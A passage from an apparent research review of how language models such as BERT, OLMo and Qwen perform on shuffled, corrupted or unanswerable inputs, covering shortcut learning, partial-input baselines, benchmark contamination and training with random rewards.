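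Such losses occur partly because models shift towards one answer. When the nouns were missing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items. Its retained share is 22% based on raw accuracy, but 49% after correcting for this bias. Like the mismatch in fine-tuned models, the bias makes the damaged text look less informative than it is.

A shuffled hypothesis still contains words such as "not" and "never", which are a cue to contradiction. If models use this cue, shuffling should reduce their accuracy less on items that a simple classifier can solve from the hypothesis alone. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that OLMo 3 32B lost 10.2 points less on those items than on the others, but they found no reliable difference for most of the commercially hosted models.

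Models could also do well on damaged text because they had memorised the test items, so the researchers built 368 new items from recent Wikipedia text, using two other language models to write the hypotheses. Some items imitate MNLI's style, and others avoid its best-known cues. With nouns removed, eight models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the others. With only nouns and verbs left, which removed words like "not", every model tested did relatively better on the items that avoid the cues. Memorisation cannot explain this pattern, because the items were new. The experiment removed words instead of shuffling them, but the cues it identified also remain after shuffling.

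### The unreadable-data attack

In the other half of their 2019 paper, Si and colleagues trained BERT on intact data and added scrambled words to the test. In one version, they joined the question and all the wrong options, shuffled the words, and put the resulting string at the end of the passage. They measured how thoroughly they had shuffled a string by

$$\text{ShuffleDegree} = \frac{\text{minimum edit distance}}{\text{sequence length}}$$

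The minimum edit distance is the smallest number of edits that turns the original string into the shuffled one. Each string was reshuffled until its edit-distance ratio passed a set threshold, and the average ratio was above 0.65. Any string that still contained a wrong option word for word was also reshuffled.

In one MCScript story, the narrator wakes at 7:00. The question is what time they wake up, and the options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". The string added to the passage is "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" It puts the words of the wrong option next to words from the question, but it is not a readable claim.

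The other versions changed the wrong options and left the passage and the correct answer alone. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Test | MC160 | MC500 | RACE-M | RACE-H | MCScript | MCScript2.0 | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Intact | 74.7 | 69.3 | 75.6 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 62.8 |
| Shuffled string added to the passage | 32.1 | 31.6 | 41.0 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 41.2 | 42.0 |
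| Wrong options replaced by a shuffled passage sentence | 37.1 | 36.7 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 30.6 |
| Readable passage sentence added to wrong options | 17.5 | 19.1 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 35.2 |
| Passage sentence added to wrong options, then all shuffled | 46.5 | 43.4 | 58.8 | 50.3 | 29.9 | 25.5 | 59.3 |

On MCScript, adding the string to the end of the passage lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 36.2%. That is more than fourteen standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing on 2,797 questions, so BERT was systematically choosing the option whose words were in the string. When scrambled story words replaced the wrong option, BERT chose them over a readable, correct answer about 85% of the time. This is strong evidence that matching words raise an option's score even when they don't form a sentence.

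This result is weaker evidence that BERT answers intact questions by keyword matching alone. Picking the option that shares the most words with the story barely beats chance on MCScript, whereas BERT scored 87.7%. BERT could evidently connect "7:00" with "seven o'clock", which share no words. Its training data also contained no unreadable options, so it was not trained to reject them.

The attacks also contradict the paper's claim that BERT cannot detect word order. On MC160, adding a readable passage sentence to the wrong options lowered accuracy to 17.5%, but accuracy was 46.5% when the researchers shuffled the words in those options. The words were the same, so the 29-point difference came from their order. The differences on MC500 and DREAM were almost as large. Si and colleagues suggest that exact matches between an option and the passage matter most on the small MCTest datasets. On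 RACE, order made hardly any difference, and on both versions of MCScript the shuffled options fooled BERT more often than the readable ones.

In a case study of one attack, Si and colleagues emptied the wrong option for a question from MCScript2.0 and refilled it word by word, using scrambled words from that option and from a passage sentence about finding a number to call. The question was when "they" brought a total of $38.25. The correct answer was "when pizza delivered", and the original wrong option was "at the counter". The wrong option's probability started at 11%. Adding "number" raised it from 21% to 54%, which Si and colleagues attribute to the number in the question. Adding "counter", from the original wrong option, lowered it to 42%, but it reached 90% by the last word.

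Si and colleagues did not test a string of scrambled words from another story as a control. If BERT chose wrong options as often with that string, matching with the passage would not be the explanation. Length could also be a cause, because several attacks make the wrong options longer. Si and colleagues dismiss it, but they report a correlation of −0.64 between the changes in length and accuracy on MCScript, which is too strong to ignore. Neither objection applies well to the attack that adds a string to the end of the passage, because it leaves the options unchanged and the string contains the words of the wrong options.

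### Word order that survives shuffling

Shuffled text can still teach a model something about word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, examined the models that Sinha and colleagues had pretrained. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in an intact sentence, using the vectors a model produced for those words. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 81.5% of the time for the ordinary model and 66.0% for the model pretrained on shuffled sentences. For a model without position embeddings (the vectors that encode each word's position), it was right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance.

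Much of this order information comes from how the researchers shuffled. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the splitting, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. A model can learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. Some original neighbours also stay together by luck. In a random order of $n$ words, each of the $n-1$ neighbouring pairs survives with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of surviving pairs is

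$$(n-1) \times \frac{1}{n} \approx 1$$

Shuffling a six-word sentence leaves, on average, one in six adjacent word pairs intact, but shuffling a RACE-M passage of average length leaves only one in 231. Si and colleagues shuffled whole passages, so their training data contained much less accidental order than shuffled sentences do. Their method also mixed words from different sentences, which loses the information about which words belonged together and can hurt performance. Sinha and colleagues pretrained one model on text with words shuffled within sentences and another on text with words shuffled across stretches of up to 512 word pieces. After fine-tuning on intact text, the first model scored 82.6% on MNLI and 68.5% on RTE, while the second scored 77.6% and 56.1%.

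The choice of tasks also partly explains why shuffled pretraining lowers GLUE scores so little. Ravishankar and colleagues tried the models on harder tasks, such as working out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The answer depends on who did the explaining, and both names fit the context equally well. Even after fine-tuning on intact text, shuffled pretraining lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 62.9% on one set of such problems, and from 62.9% to 55.7% on a larger set, WinoGrande, where chance is 50%.

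People can also tolerate some scrambling. Ravishankar and colleagues describe an experiment by Mollica and colleagues, who measured responses in the brain's language network. Shuffled sentences produced about the same response as normal ones if related words stayed close together. When those words were far apart, the response fell to the level for lists of unconnected words. A scrambled sentence may therefore be fairly readable, but a scrambled 200-word passage probably isn't. Tolerance of shuffled sentences is thus weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, but the experiment gives less reason to think that BERT could read the scrambled passages in its training data.

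### Whether large models restore scrambled input

A large model might do well on scrambled text because it can work out the original. The evidence for this is best for scrambled letters. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested GPT-4 by asking it for the original sentence and by asking it questions about scrambled passages, and reported in its subtitle that GPT-4 could handle such text "almost perfectly". *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) suggests that models can do this in English because few words become identical when their inner letters are scrambled, and those that do, such as "form" and "from", usually fit different contexts.

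Scrambled word order is harder to undo. *Word Order's Impacts* (2024) reports that ChatGPT only partly succeeded, and did worse when the disruption was deeper. Such results are hard to score because a model may produce a good sentence that isn't the original. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each of which has one correct order, but restoring four characters is very different from restoring a passage.

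The losses on shuffled MNLI suggest that recent models do not fully restore word order when they must answer immediately. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis switched off reasoning in those models and scored one-word answers. A model that could write before answering might reconstruct the sentence first, so the result may underestimate what these models can do.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models process damaged prompts internally. They deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, and tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting and replacing words lowered accuracy the most, and accuracy fell more on factual questions based on SQuAD than on science or commonsense questions.

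Garg and Beck looked for where a model repairs damaged text by replacing some of its internal activations with those from the undamaged prompt. In early layers, this had the largest effect at the damaged words. In later layers, the effect moved to undamaged words and finally to the position from which the model produces its answer. This pattern is consistent with the model gradually using information from the surrounding text to make up for the damage. Garg and Beck did not shuffle word order, so it is unclear whether models handle scrambled sentences the same way.

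Training on scrambled text can also leave a large model's abilities intact. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 52,000 instructions with responses from GPT-4. They shuffled the words of the instructions but left the accompanying texts and the responses in order, then tested the model on unshuffled benchmarks.

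| Fine-tuning data | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | TruthfulQA (true and informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 55.8 | 33.5 |
| Intact instructions | 60.9 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| Fully shuffled instructions | 62.3 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Alajrami and colleagues suggest that shuffling may push the model towards the core meaning of a task. The first two benchmarks offer little support for this, because the model did about as well or better without fine-tuning, and the differences between intact and shuffled instructions were within the variation between runs. TruthfulQA is more informative, because fine-tuning nearly doubled the score and shuffled instructions worked as well as intact ones. The responses were in perfect English and may have taught the model how to answer regardless of word order in the instructions. Many of the instructions were only a sentence long, so the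 task was probably still recoverable from the shuffled words.

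## How ability from pretraining can explain scores on a clean test

Apart from cues, the main possible explanation for BERT's scores is that BERT gained reading ability in pretraining and could use it on the intact test, which included passages.

Suppose a student who reads English well practises on all 25,421 RACE-M items with the passages missing, so that she can only guess the answers. She would learn nothing about reading from this, but she would still pass the ordinary test. In *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021), Zou, Zhang and colleagues gave 800 RACE-H questions to Chinese university students, who got 77.9% right after a warm-up of five questions per session. A good score on the clean test therefore doesn't mean that the practice items contained anything useful.

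A person who knew no English would be a better test of the items. Any score above 25% would have to come from patterns such as option length, or from matching strings of letters with the passage. BERT's knowledge of English is somewhere between that of these two people, and we can't tell where from the 2019 scores.

### Why BERT still needed a signal

The student could take the test without any practice, because she knows what a multiple-choice question is. BERT can't, because its scoring vector $w$ starts out random. Each training item moves this vector a little:

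$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \left( C_y - \sum_i p_i C_i \right)$$

As before, $C_i$ is the network's output for option $i$ and $p_i$ is that option's probability. The labelled option is $y$, and the step size is $\eta$. The update moves $w$ towards the output for the labelled option and away from the average output for all the options. Fine-tuning also changes the network that produces these outputs, but the change to $w$ alone shows how corrupted items could help.

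Suppose that, after pretraining, the output for each option partly reflects how well the option fits the text before it. In an item without a passage, that text is only the question. Correct answers will still tend to fit the question slightly better than wrong ones, so training will make $w$ favour options that fit. At test time the text also includes the passage, so the same $w$ will favour options that fit the passage too. BERT would then use the passage to choose its answers, although fine-tuning included no passages.

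BERT's pretraining makes this hypothesis plausible. BERT learned to predict whether one stretch of text followed another, using the output at the classification marker, and $w$ scores that same output.

Zou and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much ability models have before fine-tuning. On their 800 questions, BERT and two close relatives, ALBERT and RoBERTa, averaged 37.1% after pretraining alone and 73% after fine-tuning. The 37.1% presumably comes from training only the scoring vector, since the models could not choose an option without one. Two programs that compared passage and option word by word, one by spelling and one by meaning, scored 25.6% and 27.3%, so the models were probably doing more than matching words.

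The 37.1% is also well below the 51.5% that BERT scored on RACE-H after training without passages. The models in that comparison were smaller than BERT-large, but the gap suggests that training on corrupted data did more than connect a scoring vector to abilities BERT already had. It may have taught BERT cues, or changed the network so that its reading ability was easier to use.

Fine-tuning on intact items also taught the models which words in a passage were relevant. Zou and colleagues had people mark the words that mattered for each question, and the models gave these words extra weight in their deep layers only after fine-tuning. A training set without passages can't teach a model which parts of a passage are relevant. This may be one reason why BERT scored 27.5 points lower on RACE-M after training without passages than after clean training.

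When the question is missing too, an option has no text to fit, so the hypothesis predicts less benefit. BERT scored lowest in that condition on six of the seven tests, but the artefact explanation also predicts this, because removing the question removes cues. Better evidence comes from experiments in which cues in the training data can't produce the right answers. For example, Sinha and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on shuffled sentences did better on intact ones.

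### Stripped and misleading instructions

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many tasks, each with written instructions, so that it can perform new tasks from their instructions alone. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tested how much the instructions matter. They trained T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, on up to 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each item came with a definition of the task and one or two solved examples.

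In some runs they stripped the definitions, leaving only the list of permitted labels for classification tasks and nothing for most other tasks. The resulting models did almost as well as models with full definitions. However, these models also got stripped definitions at test time, so this was a partial-input baseline, not a clean test.

Other runs were closer to the 2019 design. Kung and Peng replaced the solved example in each training item with one that had the right format but a wrong answer, and tested the models with correct examples. With up to 50 training items per task, models trained with the misleading examples scored almost as well as models trained with correct ones. With 200, the models trained with correct examples scored slightly better. The training items still had correct answers, so the models could also have learned from those answers.

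Much of the improvement came from learning the format. Before tuning, T5 answered classification questions with a permitted label only 27% of the time, and its accuracy was 12.8%. After training on one item per task, it gave a permitted label 97% of the time, and its accuracy was 43%, about the same as the 42.6% scored by picking permitted labels at random. With 200 items per task, accuracy rose to 52%.

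Answering in the wrong format can also hide a model's ability. Another instruction-tuned model, T0, scored 34.0% on the same classification tasks, which is below the random program's score. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to permitted labels, it scored 51.3%. The restriction did not change the model's weights, so T0 must already have had the ability to score this high.

BERT could not have gained from format in this way. It always picks one of the options, so its format is right from the start, and a model with perfect format but no other ability would score exactly at chance. The 2019 scores are above chance, so BERT must have used something that separates right answers from wrong ones. The corrupted items had correct labels, and training on those labels could have either taught BERT cues or steered it towards features from pretraining that happen to identify correct answers.

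### Responses without their instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 1,030 pairs of instructions and good responses, replaced each instruction with an empty string, and fine-tuned a model on the responses alone. They then gave the model new, intact instructions and had another language model compare its responses with those of a model trained on the full pairs. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two models were equally good.

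Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of these comparisons without any tuning and 43.3% after training on responses alone. For OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%.

The researchers checked whether the responses revealed their instructions. Just under 10% of the responses began by rephrasing the instruction, but removing most of this rephrasing barely changed OLMo's result. The researchers also considered that the models might have seen instruction data in pretraining. OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any, and its results were similar to Llama's.

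A shortcut is unlikely to explain this, because there are no answer options with cues in them. When a user asks for a tiramisu recipe, a model has to connect the request with the right kind of response. Learning that good responses tend to be long isn't enough for that, and the tuning data contained no requests.

The models could make this connection before tuning. Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning, where chance is 50%. Untuned models therefore usually give the right response a higher probability than a wrong one, but they give it a lower probability than text that isn't a response at all, such as a further request for a cake recipe.

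Even training on the wrong kind of response can help. After training only on poems with their titles, Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons on general instructions. After training on chess games, it won 2.1%, no better than the untuned model. The data apparently has to resemble a response in some way, although a slight resemblance may be enough. The untuned model won 24.4% with three handwritten rules that slowly raised the probability of stopping, penalised repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words.

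These results are the clearest case of a model passing a clean test with ability from pretraining, though they don't apply directly to BERT. The Llama model has billions of parameters and had learned to continue text, so it could express its abilities by writing, while BERT had to express them through one new vector. The responses in the tuning data were also complete and well written, unlike a scrambled passage.

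### Coin-toss rewards on damaged questions

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed the correct answers as well. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own responses and a program rewards some of them. For each question the model wrote four responses, and each response got a reward of 1 or 0. The method, GRPO, compares each reward with the others in its group:

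$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{S_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $S_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give $A_i$ values of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Normally a response earns 1 if its answer is correct. With a random reward, a coin toss decides. Swapping heads and tails would reverse every $A_i$, so the rewards push the model in no particular direction on average. The weights still move, as in a random walk, and where they can go depends on the responses that the model writes. (This holds for the raw gradient. The optimiser transforms it, so the actual updates need not average zero.)

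The model was a checkpoint (a saved copy) of OLMo-2 7B from late in mid-training, a stage that follows the main pretraining and uses more selective data, including school mathematics. Mao and colleagues trained it for 500 steps on five kinds of question and always tested it on the same 200 intact arithmetic word problems. The model scored 20.5% on these problems before the random-reward training.

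The first kind of training question was an intact problem of the same sort. The second was such a problem with its words shuffled but its numbers still present. The third was an exam question on an unrelated subject, without digits or answer options. The fourth was a string of random tokens (words and word pieces). All four came with an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the fifth condition, random tokens replaced the whole prompt, including the instruction.

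| Training questions | Runs | Best (%) | Mean (%) | Median (%) | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact problems | 32 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 3 | 15 |
| Shuffled problems | 16 | 55.5 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions | 16 | 86.5 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 68.5 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 4 | 8 |
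| Random tokens alone | 32 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 0 | 0 |

After training on random tokens with the instruction, the best run solved 137 of the 200 problems. Luck with the test questions can't explain this, since the standard error at 20.5% is only 2.9 points. The run had no real problems to learn from and its rewards were independent of the answers, so the ability to solve the problems must have come almost entirely from earlier training.

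With random tokens alone, every score was between 14.5% and 23%. By one rough measure, the weights changed about as much as in the other random-token condition, so the training did affect the model, but it had little effect on arithmetic.

### Why the best run misleads

The best run shows that a high score is possible, but it is weak evidence of what this kind of training usually does. The 32 runs with random tokens and the instruction averaged 17.5%, and 19 of them ended below the starting score of 20.5%. Their standard deviation was about 16 points, compared with 1.7 for random tokens alone.

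As with random guessers, the best score also rises with the number of attempts. If each run has a probability $q$ of gaining more than ten points, the probability that at least one of $n$ runs does so is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Four of the 32 runs gained that much, so the chance $q$ that a single run does is about 12.5%. The chance that at least one run does rises to 66% with eight runs and 99% with 32, although the training is no better. For the same reason, the best of 16 runs in the table is not comparable with the best of 32.

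Choosing the best of the 32 runs also requires the correct answers, which the training was supposed to do without. Mao and colleagues calculate that selecting one of $N$ runs adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. For 32 runs that is only five bits, but one bit is enough to choose a good model over a bad one.

The score also depends on when it is measured. One run on unrelated questions reached 86.0% at step 300 and ended at 22.5%. Another was at 18.5% at step 400 and ended at 86.5%. The mean for unrelated questions is above the starting score only because of that second run, and without it the mean would be 19.1%.

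The statistics therefore support a narrower conclusion, that the instruction made large changes in the model's arithmetic scores more likely, whether up or down. Half of the runs with the instruction changed by more than ten points, compared with none of the runs without it, and this difference is far too large to be chance. The difference in large gains alone, four runs against none, is not statistically significant.

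Even this may not be due to the instruction alone. Mao and colleagues excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer" from the random tokens only in the condition without the instruction. Adding the instruction to random tokens with the same exclusions would have separated the two effects. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also changed more with the instruction, but with eight runs per condition, those differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

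Training on the shuffled problems, the nearest equivalent to the 2019 corrupted training sets, made the model worse on average, and training on intact problems did no better. An important difference is that the labels in the 2019 experiment always pushed BERT towards the correct option. Ability from pretraining may be enough for a high score, but without labels or correct rewards a model reaches that score only occasionally.

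### The same network with less pretraining

Mao and colleagues also trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and mid-training, using intact problems with either correct or random rewards.

After only 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much, and the two average gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points. At the end of the main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the starting score of 2.5% by 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. Another 5 billion tokens of mid-training brought the starting score to 13.5%, and random rewards then added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

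The average gain from random rewards was not stable after that. It ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points over the twelve mid-training checkpoints and was above ten at only three. Still, large gains came only after a lot of training, as the pretrained-ability explanation predicts.

Some of the low starting scores also come from how the model presents its answers. After solving a problem, a checkpoint often invented another question and answered it, and the scoring program could then score the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything from the start of a new question, the score at the end of the main pretraining rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. Much of the 79.5-point gain from correct rewards may therefore have come from learning to stop after the first answer. The same rule raised the first mid-training checkpoint's score only from 13.5% to 14.5%, so learning to stop doesn't explain that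 checkpoint's gains from random rewards.

Another experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to BERT's training. The model learned from worked solutions that were either complete or had all numbers masked in both the problem and the solution. Complete solutions began to help at earlier checkpoints, while masked solutions had their strongest effect later. This order makes sense if masked solutions mainly teach the form of an answer, which helps only a model that can already do the arithmetic.

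But the evidence from masked solutions is weak. Mao and colleagues read 22 of the scores off the lines of an older figure and have no results for individual runs, so the spread between runs is unknown. The figure shows the best scores, so it has the same selection problem as before, and they could not confirm that the training budgets and evaluation matched those of the other experiments. A solution without numbers also shows which steps to take, such as multiplying before subtracting, so it may teach some mathematics as well as form.

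### The dispute over random rewards on intact questions

Random rewards first attracted attention in experiments with ordinary mathematics questions. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards could greatly improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, reports a gain of 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for these results and consider the question open.

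Shao and colleagues proposed that the optimiser is responsible. GRPO usually limits how far training can move a token's probability from its old value. Rewards stop having an effect once the probability has risen by 20%, and penalties stop having one once it has fallen by 20%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its lower limit is 0.68, but its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random penalties are therefore sometimes cut off while random rewards never are, so the token becomes more likely. A token at 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it doesn't drift in this way.

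In this way, random rewards would strengthen what the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of code, which suits mathematics problems.

This limit can't be necessary for the gains, though. In 55 of the runs by Mao and colleagues, no token went past it, yet random rewards raised one model from 16.0% to 85.5%. Chen and colleagues had already argued that the bias was too small to explain the improvement.

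Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains to contamination. When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly.

In one example, the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen supplied the rest of the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then solved it. This is strong evidence that the benchmark was in Qwen's training data. Random rewards could then have helped it retrieve memorised answers.

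Part of the apparent gain also came from the prompt format. The untuned Qwen models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template. Wu and colleagues found that training largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without the template. The model recovered performance that an unsuitable prompt had suppressed, much as T0 did when it could only give permitted labels.

To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains with five steps, and these mostly disappeared with ten. They conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, was the main cause, since a strong model should have improved on the new problems with random rewards too.

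But the new problems are very different from MATH-500. One five-step answer is 8586.00036544592, and a model can be good at competition mathematics without being able to calculate that. A fairer comparison would use new word problems about as difficult as the old ones. The problems that Mao and colleagues generated are closer to this, and some runs improved greatly on them, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. OLMo-2 was trained on similar problems in mid-training, which could have taught it the method without giving it the answers to the new problems.

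Chen and colleagues favour model strength as the explanation. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model because it writes fewer wrong responses that a coin toss could reward. Mao and colleagues tested whether model strength was a sufficient explanation by training two checkpoints, one from the end of main pretraining and one from early in mid-training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. They did 16 runs for each combination.

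| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same material, so the number of wrong responses that were rewarded can't explain the difference between the two checkpoints. But the runs varied so much that only one of the six planned tests was significant after correction. That test showed that the later checkpoint changed more when both learned from the earlier one's responses, but not that it improved more.

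The comparison also depends on the scoring rule. If the scorer ignores everything after the start of a new question, the earlier checkpoint is more accurate before training, at 41.5% against 14.5% for the later one. Under this rule, random rewards lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of the responses, and raised the later checkpoint's average to 38.4% or 39.3%. The weaker model improved and the stronger one got worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect from model strength. Mao and colleagues have not validated this scoring rule, so these results are a reason for caution about both explanations.

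The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Wu and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards on new problems, and in most of the conditions Mao and colleagues tried, the average run did not improve either. The large gains came from a minority of runs, which an experiment with only a few runs could easily miss.

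## Answerable and un-answerable items as training material

BERT did much better on RACE-M after training on intact items than after training on items without passages, so it learned something from the intact items that it did not learn from the corrupted ones. Most likely, it practiced connecting a question with a passage. A model gets that practice only from items it needs both texts to answer, and it can answer many intact items without using both.

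### Items that BERT can answer without the question

In *MRC Examples Answerable by BERT without a Question are Less Effective*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) sorted the 87,599 training items of the original SQuAD by whether BERT needed the question. They divided the source articles into ten groups. For each group, they fine-tuned BERT on the other nine, once with the questions and once without, then tested both models on the held-out group, again with and without questions. The table shows how many items each model answered exactly right.

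| Training items | Tested with questions | Tested without questions |
|---|---|---|
| With questions | 60,668 (69.3%) | 3,682 (4.2%) |
| Without questions | 11,498 (13.1%) | 10,008 (11.4%) |

The second row includes the control that was missing in 2019. When BERT had trained without questions, providing them at test time raised its score by only 1.7 points. Nearly all of its score came from guessing which words in a passage someone would ask about, so even with its pretraining, it could make little use of questions after this kind of training. The result may not apply to multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to judge how well each option fits the text.

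Li and colleagues called an item easy if BERT had answered it correctly in any of the three conditions where questions were missing from training, testing or both. This gave 12,487 easy items and 75,112 hard ones. They then trained new models on equal numbers of intact items, either all easy or all hard. On SQuAD's development set, the model trained on hard items did significantly better than the one trained on easy items (p < 0.01). Two other language models, SpanBERT and XLNet, gave similar results.

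The answers to easy items tend to be near the start of the passage. A model can therefore fit many of these items by marking a likely phrase in the first sentence or two, and training then does little to teach it to use the question. That strategy works badly on the development set, where a normally trained BERT got only 6.1% of the answers right without the questions.

Answer position could also explain the result more directly, because a model trained on easy items learns to predict answers that appear early. Comparing easy and hard sets with the same spread of answer positions would have separated the two explanations. Li and colleagues also found that hard items were no better than a random sample of the same size. This is weak evidence about whether easy items do harm, because about 86% of a random sample is hard.

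### The proportion of shortcut items

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) controlled the mix of items directly. They made two versions of several thousand SQuAD items, one with a shortcut and one without. One question asks when Luther graduated. In the challenging version, the passage gives the year he entered university, 1501, and the year he received his master's degree, 1506, so a model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about 1501, so a model can pick the only date.

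They trained BERT and an older reading model, BiDAF, on mixtures in which 0% to 90% of the items had the shortcut. BiDAF's F1 on challenging questions was 69% when no training items had the shortcut and 55% when 90% did. BERT's score fell too. Both models' scores on shortcut questions changed much less.

The models learned the shortcut first even when only 10% of the items had it. The shortcut was easier to learn. BERT reached an F1 of 90% on its own training items after 250 steps with shortcut items and 350 steps with challenging ones. Later in training, the gap between the two kinds of question stopped growing and sometimes narrowed when 10% of the items had the shortcut, but it stayed wide when 90% did.

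Lai and colleagues suggest that the few unsolved items gave the models too little reason to learn more. Training follows the gradient of the average loss, which is

$$g = s\,g_{\text{shortcut}} + (1-s)\,g_{\text{challenging}}$$

where $s$ is the share of shortcut items. Once a model has solved those, the first term is close to zero. If $s$ is 0.9, what remains is a tenth as strong as it would be in a training set made only of challenging items.

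However, the training sets were all the same size, so adding shortcut items meant removing challenging ones. When shortcut items make up 90% of the 6,306 training items in the dataset with the Luther question, only about 630 challenging items remain. Training on those 630 alone would show how much of the 14-point loss comes from having too few useful examples and how much comes from the shortcut items.

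Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared two shortcuts on RACE: picking the option that shares the most words with the passage and question, and picking the option that contains "and", the word in RACE's options most strongly correlated with the label. Early in training, BERT and RoBERTa relied more on shared words, and "and" became more important only later. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may already recognise shared words, but needs many examples to learn a habit of one dataset's writers. That would fit BERT's poor result on the small MC160 dataset after training on the options alone.

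They also varied the share of training items on which a shortcut fails. On RACE, BERT did equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails when that share was 80% for the "and" shortcut and 90% for the shared-words shortcut. On SQuAD, the share was 70% for the shortcut of looking for the answer in the first sentence. For the shortcut of matching the question's words with a sentence, almost no share closed the gap between the two kinds of question. The remaining gap doesn't prove that BERT was still using the shortcut, because a question that repeats the passage's wording is easier for a good reader too.

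### Wrong labels on intact text

The un-answerable items from 2019 had damaged text and correct labels. Sen and Saffari instead left the text intact and replaced the answers to some answerable training items with random words from the same passage. The table gives BERT's F1 on the answerable questions in the unaltered tests.

| Dataset | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
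| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 32.1 |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 50.8 | 30.2 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 36.6 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| QuAC | 20.3 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

BERT kept 41% of its F1 on SQuAD and none on TriviaQA when 90% of the labels were wrong. Sen and Saffari thought random words were unlikely to carry any signal, and concluded that some SQuAD questions must be trivially answerable without reading comprehension.

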